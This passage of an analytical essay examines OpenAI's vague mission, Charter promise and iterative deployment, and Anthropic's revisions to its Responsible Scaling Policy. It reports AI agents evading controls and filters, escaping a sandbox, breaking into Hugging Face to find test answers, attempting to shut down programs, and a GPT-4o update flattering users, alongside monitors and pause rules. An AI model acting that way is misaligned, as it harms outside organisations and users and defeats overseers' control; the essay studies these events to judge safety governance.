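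Altman's principles leave similar room for interpretation. He writes that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its constraints as it gains evidence, a position that both cautious and impatient readers can endorse. He also attributes the company's huge purchases of compute to its belief in universal prosperity, so the same expansion can be justified on commercial and humanitarian grounds. OpenAI (2026) began its public policy agenda for lawmakers that June with the same mission and principles.

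These readings came into open conflict in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. They wrote that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Someone who reads the mission as a duty to prevent harm could defend that statement, but the employees cited it as evidence that the directors were unfit to oversee the company. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

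The employees won this dispute because OpenAI could not operate without them, not because of the mission's wording. *Leading Change*, a paper on leadership in social movements, quotes a passage that helps explain why leaders who depend on their members prefer vague goals. Leaders of voluntary associations have little power to make members do what they want, and broad goals help them hold the organisation together, whereas explicit goals help it get a task done. OpenAI's staff are employees, but many could easily have found work elsewhere, so its leaders depended on their consent more than leaders of most companies do.

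### When the mission did constrain OpenAI

The mission constrained OpenAI more during the restructuring, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce it. They oversee whether OpenAI's nonprofit uses its assets only for its stated purposes, as a charity must. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with both offices. The final settlement let a safety committee of the nonprofit halt a release, and it required the business's directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

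Neither official needed an exact definition of benefit to humanity. The mission was vague, but it could still constrain OpenAI because someone outside OpenAI could interpret it and refuse permission.

Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is about as broad: the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance that purpose against profit, so a member of the public who thinks the company has harmed humanity cannot sue on these grounds. Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose some of its directors. The trustees could use that power to replace directors who neglect the purpose, but they would first have to decide what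 it requires. Anthropic makes more specific commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where ambiguous capability thresholds can cause a similar problem.

### The promise to assist a rival

The promise in OpenAI's Charter was more concrete than the company's mission because it described a situation and what OpenAI would do in it. But the promise left open several questions that OpenAI would have to answer in order to keep it.

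| Words in the Charter | What OpenAI would have to decide |
|---|---|
| "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" | Whether a competitor's values and safety work are good enough |
| "comes close to building AGI" | Which work counts as economically valuable, and how near the rival is |
| "before we do" | Which company is ahead, although each keeps its best models private |
| "stop competing with and start assisting" | Whether to withdraw products, and what staff, research or computing power to hand over |

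OpenAI wrote in the Charter that "a typical triggering condition might be" a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years, but it did not say whose estimate counts. If OpenAI's own forecasters put that chance at 45% and outside forecasters put it at 55%, the condition is met only on the outside estimate. Even if everyone agreed on 55%, OpenAI could put its own chance of success at 60% and argue that the rival was not ahead, or it could argue that the case was not typical.

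OpenAI has since made the condition harder to apply. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single breakthrough and now saw development as a continuous process. This may describe AI progress better, but if progress is continuous, there is no obvious point at which a rival comes close to AGI. OpenAI could have responded by tying the promise to particular abilities.

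Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic already qualifies as such a competitor and that OpenAI should give way to it. The essay relies largely on Anthropic's safety-focused culture and training methods, which are relevant to whether Anthropic is safety-conscious. But the charter commitment also depends on whether Anthropic is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. Someone at OpenAI could dispute any of these points, and nobody outside the company has the authority to overrule them.

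OpenAI's leaders could also lose their business by deciding that a rival qualified. They would give up revenue while still owing suppliers for compute and answering to investors who had paid for growth. They might have to clear an agreement between two leading competitors with antitrust authorities, and the rival might not want their help. The Charter left such details to "case-by-case agreements", which is sensible when nobody can foresee the rival or the circumstances. But OpenAI would then have to start difficult negotiations when it feared there was too little time.

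In the 2026 principles, the closest thing to the promise to assist a rival is Altman's statement that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader in one respect, because it could apply regardless of which developer is ahead or what its values are. But he states it only as an expectation, and does not say what would start such a period or who would declare it. In the same post he promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet he does not explain why the promise to assist a rival is missing.

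### Vague aims and vague stopping rules

The best argument for a broad mission is that it lets a company pursue things its founders did not foresee. The BCG Henderson Institute, a research arm of the consultancy that wrote the Honda report, uses Google as its example. Google's goal of organising the world's information helped executives see that maps belonged with search, whereas a target for the number of search users would have made maps look irrelevant. Google also closed many other products that fitted the same goal, so the example shows that broad goals permit exploration, but not that they lead to good choices.

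OpenAI's history also supports the argument. If its founders had defined the mission as building a household robot, Radford's language models might have looked like a distraction. Altman makes a similar case in his fifth principle, adaptability, where he says OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions as it learns. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's leaders keep the goal broad on purpose.

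The drawback is that a company with such a goal can hardly fail by its own standards. OpenAI could cite the mission to justify releasing a model early, because people would benefit sooner, or holding it back, because it might hurt them. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course in its adaptability principle. OpenAI could therefore cite that principle to justify abandoning any of the other four.

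Quinn's executives avoided much of this problem because customers and accountants judged their trials. General Mills could leave "greatness" undefined and still see whether a toy company was losing money. A trial also needs a stopping rule, which is a result, chosen in advance, that would end it. Managers who agree to sell a business after three years of losses can get out even if they misjudged it. But if the rule is to sell when the business "no longer contributes to greatness", they will decide what that means after seeing the results, when they have the most reason to be lenient.

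Quinn's reasons for vagueness mostly concern goals that people are still forming. He wanted executives to avoid committing to a destination too early, but a stopping rule commits a company only to leaving a course that has gone badly. A vague rule would do little to protect learning, since the company can keep exploring until the rule applies. His point about opponents is reversed here, because a precise rule gives critics something to hold the company to, which is much of its purpose.

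A precise stopping rule can still be bad. A developer may pick a measure that does not track danger, or its staff may learn to satisfy the measure, as the repair staff at Sears did. The developer may also not know yet which abilities will matter most. That is a good reason to revise a rule as evidence comes in, but the developer can still name the people who will apply it, give them the evidence, set them a deadline and publish what they decide.

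OpenAI accepted part of such a procedure in its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft. A declaration of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, so the companies agreed that independent experts would check any such declaration. OpenAI never named anyone to check whether a rival had come close enough to AGI for OpenAI to stop competing with it.

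## OpenAI's iterative deployment from GPT-2 to Astra

OpenAI has held back, paused or withdrawn its models several times since 2019, though it has never announced that a rival is close enough to AGI that OpenAI will stop competing with it. Whether its iterative deployment works like Quinn's trial projects depends on what OpenAI learned at each stage before going further, and on who bore the consequences when a trial went wrong.

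### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. It published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and complained that they couldn't study the full model.

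OpenAI released the rest over nine months, with a larger version in May, one about half the full size in August and the full model in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied the versions and their effects. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the text on a ten-point scale. The full model's text scored 6.91 and the half-size version's 6.72, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to publish the full model. It also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

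OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was close to Quinn's method, since the company took small steps and waited for evidence from one before taking the next. But it published the model's weights, so it could not take back a version that people had downloaded.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and let approved developers use the model over the internet. Developers joined a waiting list, OpenAI reviewed their products before launch, and it could cut off anyone who misused the model. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. It had worried most about disinformation, but it later reported that the misuse it found included advertising for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Keeping the weights private also gave OpenAI something to sell, so we can't tell from the release whether caution or commercial interest mattered more.

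### Brundage's objection to the 2025 statement

By March 2025 OpenAI had made iterative deployment a principle. *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company learns about safety from deployment as well as from theory. OpenAI argued that if AI went from harmless to world-changing in one jump, developers could practice for it only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as it said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected AGI to be one point in a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

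Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI for several years, objected that this misdescribed the GPT-2 decision. Ijaz reports in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company* that Brundage said OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared what it learned at each stage, and that security experts had appreciated its caution. The dates support him. OpenAI withheld the full model at first, then released GPT-2 in four stages and gathered evidence between them, which is iterative deployment in any ordinary sense.

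The dispute affects how much evidence a developer needs before it holds a model back. If OpenAI was too cautious with GPT-2, the lesson is to release a model unless someone can show it is dangerous. If GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment, holding a model back while the evidence is unclear is part of iterative deployment. Brundage feared that OpenAI was preparing to dismiss safety concerns as overreactions.

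The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supported iterative deployment for the models of the time. He thought the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI had sensibly tested them while it could still turn the model off. Turning the model off was more feasible for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, because nobody could recall GPT-2's weights once they were published. His stronger point was that progress may not be continuous. He saw GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models as possible jumps, and expected later jumps where existing safety methods might stop working. Experience with one system helps with the next only if the two fail in similar ways. Mowshowitz concluded that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if a developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

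### An update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot praised absurd business ideas and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and restored the earlier version in about a day.

OpenAI explained the error over the following week. It had trained the update with an added signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened another one that limited flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to prefer the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It later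 called this the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over such concerns even when the figures looked good.

Quinn's method can cope with this kind of error because OpenAI could restore the old version, the company's survival was never in doubt, and the fault was so easy to see that people complained within days. The decision to launch was less sound. User ratings measured whether people liked an answer, so they helped to cause the flattery and to hide it during the trial. The testers had noticed something that did not show up in the ratings, but the people responsible for the launch gave more weight to the ratings.

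Users bore most of the harm. About half a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI acknowledged that flattery could harm people's mental health or encourage risky behaviour. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

### The long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI ran a much smaller trial, giving limited internal access to a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. This was the same model that disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case OpenAI had told it to report a result only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour getting around the controls and then posted the result on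 a public website, as the task's general instructions required. In another case it evaded a filter while trying to obtain other systems' private answers.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company had designed many of its controls to judge one action at a time, but actions that look acceptable individually can together lead to a result that nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that watches the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account on July 20, and reported no serious evasion since.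 It did not say how long the pause had lasted.

This episode fits Quinn's account better than the flattering update does. OpenAI kept the trial small, stopped it after bad results and changed its safeguards before resuming. However, it could not fully reverse the public posting, because other people had seen the method before OpenAI took the post down, even though it did so quickly. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries in a public contest that cite it, including one from an Anthropic model. A dangerous method could have spread the same way.

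OpenAI also assessed its own fixes. One of its examples of low-severity behavior is the model's attempt to shut down every program it had permission to stop on one machine, which failed only because the command timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated that attempt as more severe.

### The Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately began exchanging messages, got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They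 obtained some private data. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents persisted partly because many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first messaged each other on May 12, during training. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents in the same kind of cyber test. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took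 the service offline, closed some of the gaps and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Agents had reached the internet again by the next day, and they compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

OpenAI had therefore received feedback about six weeks before the break-in, but took its next steps without using it. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. The executives Quinn studied picked up such warnings through informal contacts, which work over months, whereas OpenAI's agents regained internet access within a day or so of the restart.

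OpenAI also failed to apply what it had learned in one part of its work to another. The long-running model had taught it that agents needed close monitoring, and it already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and internal use, but it did not run those monitors on the cyber tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

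Hugging Face bore much of the burden of this lesson. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed later that month that the agents had also entered accounts on four other services. These organisations and account holders had not agreed to take part in a trial.

OpenAI's survival was never at risk, so the incident satisfies Quinn's fifth condition if we consider only the firm. Much of what outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI, but it let two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

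### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 overlapped, and none stopped all of its work. Several applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Other research and work on products |
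| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28, or at most about five and a half weeks after it discovered the incident | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Work on its upcoming Astra model that did not meet new security requirements | From August 7, with a significant share still on hold on August 18 | Astra work that met the requirements |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after a second escape | From September 25, with no end date announced at the time | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |

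OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says that the first pause lasted two weeks and that the new controls brought great cost and delay to the company's research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused only some aspects of training and that work on customers' products continued. OpenAI's largest training run was delayed for longer than two weeks.

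OpenAI also changed its rule for stopping. On June 27 the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is the kind of precise stopping rule that OpenAI's mission lacks, and it doesn't change the broad goal.

OpenAI was less exact about when work could resume. In August it said it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before starting the largest run, but it did not publish how much would be enough. It started the run ten days later. It may well have had good grounds, but outsiders had no standard to judge them by.

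### The cost of monitoring and the rewritten rules

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference, which means running a model to produce answers or actions, is only part of training. If a training run uses 60 units of compute to have the model attempt tasks and 40 to update its weights, monitoring the attempts adds 12 units, or 12%, to the total. Constantin's figure of a fifth of the machine is too high for a run like this one, but the added compute is still substantial for a developer that is short of chips.

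OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". It requires OpenAI to reduce a High model's risks sufficiently before releasing it. Only a Critical model's risks must also be reduced during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not rated any of the models in the Hugging Face incident as Critical, yet they harmed outsiders during internal testing. The framework left this gap because it was organised mainly around release, so OpenAI's decision to revise it was a response to a real mistake.

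OpenAI could also use the rewrite to loosen the rules. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the 2025 version already let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Comparing the old and new versions should show whether OpenAI requires more or less evidence at each threshold.

It is also unclear who monitors all these risks together. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among specialists in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that its leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement work all report to one head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. Whether OpenAI meets Quinn's fourth condition depends less on the team's name than on whether the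 head of safety hears about a warning in one area in time and can stop work in another.

### Astra

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber ability, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. A model reaches this threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

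On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which the company had never applied to a model before. OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough for release and that it would make Astra available soon. Astra had launched by September 11, as Siddiqui (2026) shows in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

OpenAI had some test results before taking this step. When people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test put models in conditions like those before the Hugging Face incident, with hard tasks and tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none.

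The remaining 8.5% in the first test is about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on filters and monitoring outside the model. The second test is encouraging but narrow, because OpenAI designed it and had trained its newer models against the behaviour that caused the July incident. Future incidents may look different, as the company warned in August.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Quinn would recognise this gradual expansion. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is a much smaller harm than Hugging Face suffered from a lack of caution.

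### A second escape

On September 20, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot while working on an ordinary search task, not a cyber test. OpenAI said its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and on September 25 it announced a pause in other training of its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested the system further.

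Only the first assumption failed. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. In July, agents had been on the internet for eleven days before OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to them. The company had clearly learned to detect an escape, which let it stop the run early.

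OpenAI had not learned to prevent its AI agents from escaping. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades from August had proved insufficient. OpenAI decided to begin a new run instead of restarting the affected one, and to do more work on the model's behaviour, even though the model's training had already penalised such escapes.

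OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI told the agencies involved, and the incidents did not appear to have exposed any private information. OpenAI was still receiving feedback about the summer's tests after it had investigated the Hugging Face incident, strengthened its controls and released Astra, which is late by Quinn's third condition.

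OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, so the cost of each pause matters. Siddiqui reported that in September the company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because of demand for Astra. Such demand, like Anthropic's compute contracts, makes it easier to pause training than to delay a release.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared checks

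In September Altman discussed with staff whether rival developers might agree on a voluntary pause. On November 30 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They proposed a series of thresholds that developers could pass only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should lie or what a developer would have to show to pass it, though it suggested measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text.

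OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. This is a plausible argument for common rules, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to wait for others before binding itself. The proposal would require a developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before taking a step, whereas in July OpenAI discovered afterwards that its own were inadequate. Someone would still have to choose the thresholds and judge the evidence, and would need the authority to order a pause. If each developer did this for itself, the agreement would have the same weakness as OpenAI's old promise to assist a rival.

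### Whether the public becomes the test

OpenAI defends iterative deployment mainly by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and its own history supports this. Its staff guessed wrong about how people would misuse GPT-3, its tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, and its staff discovered failures in the long-running model while using it.

Critics object that iterative deployment tests models on the public. The objection is strongest when a smaller trial could have found the same fault. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a developer that examines 3,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of seeing it, so it doesn't need hundreds of millions of users. For a fault that appears once in a million conversations, the developer would need to examine about three million to have the same chance. Wide release is therefore most useful for finding rare faults.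 Using it this way is tolerable when the faults are mild, but hard to justify when one case could do great damage.

The flattering update was probably one of the common faults. Testers had already sensed a problem, and a longer trial with volunteers might have confirmed it. The long-running model is better evidence for OpenAI's approach, because the company exposed staff first and still found what the tests had missed. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a developer can responsibly take more risks in a closed deployment than in an open one, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

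The Hugging Face incident is harder to fit into this debate because OpenAI hadn't released the model that did most of the damage. Once agents can get out of a sandbox, a developer may expose outsiders to them simply by testing them. It can't protect the public just by testing internally first, so it has to meet some of its release standards before it begins testing or even training.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI because he thought the company could still help, and asked outsiders to judge it by behaviour and results they can verify.

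By that measure, OpenAI deserves credit for stopping work several times in 2026, as Mowshowitz asked of iterative deployment. But it paused the long-running model after the model evaded its controls, and it paused frontier training twice after agents escaped. August 7 was the only time it stopped some work because a test had shown what a model might be able to do, before that model was known to have harmed anyone.

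## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: freedom to revise against a binding promise

A developer can promise in advance to stop before its model harms anyone. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with goals it grades itself on, regular risk reports, and outside review in some cases. Quinn might well have approved, since he advised executives to keep early commitments tentative. But other people have less reason to rely on a promise that the company can rewrite.

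### What makes a promise believable

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, so the enemy has to take his stand seriously. Schelling also pointed out that companies have a legal right to be sued. Without that right, courts could not hold a company to its promises, and it would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts. Precommitment means binding oneself in advance, so that a later change of mind carries a penalty or is impossible. By this reasoning, a promise influences others only if whoever made it would lose more than they gained by breaking it.

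Suppose developer A pledges to pause training when its models reach a dangerous ability, and hopes that developer B will then pause too. If A breaks the pledge and keeps training, it gains 10 units of benefit but also incurs a penalty, because some staff resign, some customers leave and regulators start asking questions. If the penalty is 6, A ends up 4 ahead by breaking the pledge. B can work that out, so it ignores the pledge. B believes the pledge only if the penalty exceeds 10, because A would then be worse off breaking it.

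Now suppose A has reserved the right to revise the pledge, provided it publishes the change. It can revise the pledge one day and resume training the next without breaking its word, so B has to consider the penalty for revising. If half of the people who would have punished a broken pledge accept the revision as legitimate, that penalty might be 7.5 instead of 15. A then gains by revising, and B goes back to ignoring the pledge. A would keep the pledge only if more than two-thirds of those people treated the revision as a breach.

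A could sincerely make the pledge when breaking it would gain only 3, then find three years later that the gain has grown to 10. The right to revise also has value, because the pledge may turn out to be a mistake. If there is a 40% chance that pausing would protect nobody, a pledge that A cannot leave carries a 40% chance of giving up 10 for nothing.

Schelling described a way to build trust in steps that resembles Quinn's reasoning. If two parties each promise a large payment on condition that the other pays, both will be tempted to cheat. If they split the payments into small instalments, each can test the other's good faith at little risk. This works less well when the last instalment is much bigger than the rest. A developer may keep its promises about weak models for years and still face a far larger temptation to break them when it builds a very powerful one.

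### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

Anthropic built the first version of its policy from if-then commitments, which tied stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to capability thresholds. ASL-3, for example, came to include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, as well as tighter security around the model's weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the central sentence of version 1.0, which committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safeguards in time.

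Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained that it could not specify the right safeguards for models several generations away, and hoped to fill in the details once it understood those models better. The executives Quinn studied delayed setting precise goals for the same reason. However, Anthropic had already promised to pause if it could not meet these levels, so it was bound by requirements it had not yet written.

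The early versions also contained exceptions, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how these widened. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2.0, it said it might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

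The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Introduced safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model is far enough from each threshold; doubled the interval between full assessments to six months; added a threshold for AI research |
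| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Replaced the commitment to pause with public goals, risk reports and some external review |
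| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; guaranteed unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; required Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

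When Anthropic published version 2.0, it reviewed its first year under the policy. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways it had fallen short. It completed one round of tests three days late, changed some tests that the policy had specified, left basic techniques out of others, and in one area had not designed its tests to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed both more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance.

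### What replaced the commitment to pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could stand in for the few experts able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that developers in general go much further, with security that could stop well-funded attackers from stealing the weights. Under the old policy, Anthropic had presented some of its industry-wide recommendations as its own commitments.

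The second new element is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls these "not hard commitments" but goals against which the company will openly grade itself. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its own filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of public contests.

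Third, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic argues that a model is acceptable mainly because rivals' models create similar dangers anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

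Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticism. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

The revised policy is closer than the original to Quinn's mix of exact near-term targets and a vague long-term goal. Anthropic now has dated goals for the next year or so, and for more powerful models it asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is low instead of a fixed list of safeguards. But Anthropic is asking people outside the company to accept a risk based on its promises, which Quinn's executives were not doing.

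### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This means feedback arrives after the next step, so Quinn's third condition is not met.

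Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and lawmakers to act. By 2026 it thought American policy favoured competitiveness and growth, and that there was little federal interest in safety.

The third reason was that one company could not achieve some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, whose highest security standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that standard to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

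Anthropic's third reason is a good argument against promising to build a safeguard by a certain date. It does less to justify dropping the pause, because Anthropic had promised only to stop if it could not build the safeguard. To justify dropping the pause, Anthropic needs its further claim that stopping alone would make the world less safe, since less careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

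### Karnofsky's case for revising

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of the policy. He had helped the research group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He thinks that developers should make rigid commitments only when they can be confident the commitments will still be right when they apply, and that these are harder to get right than he once believed.

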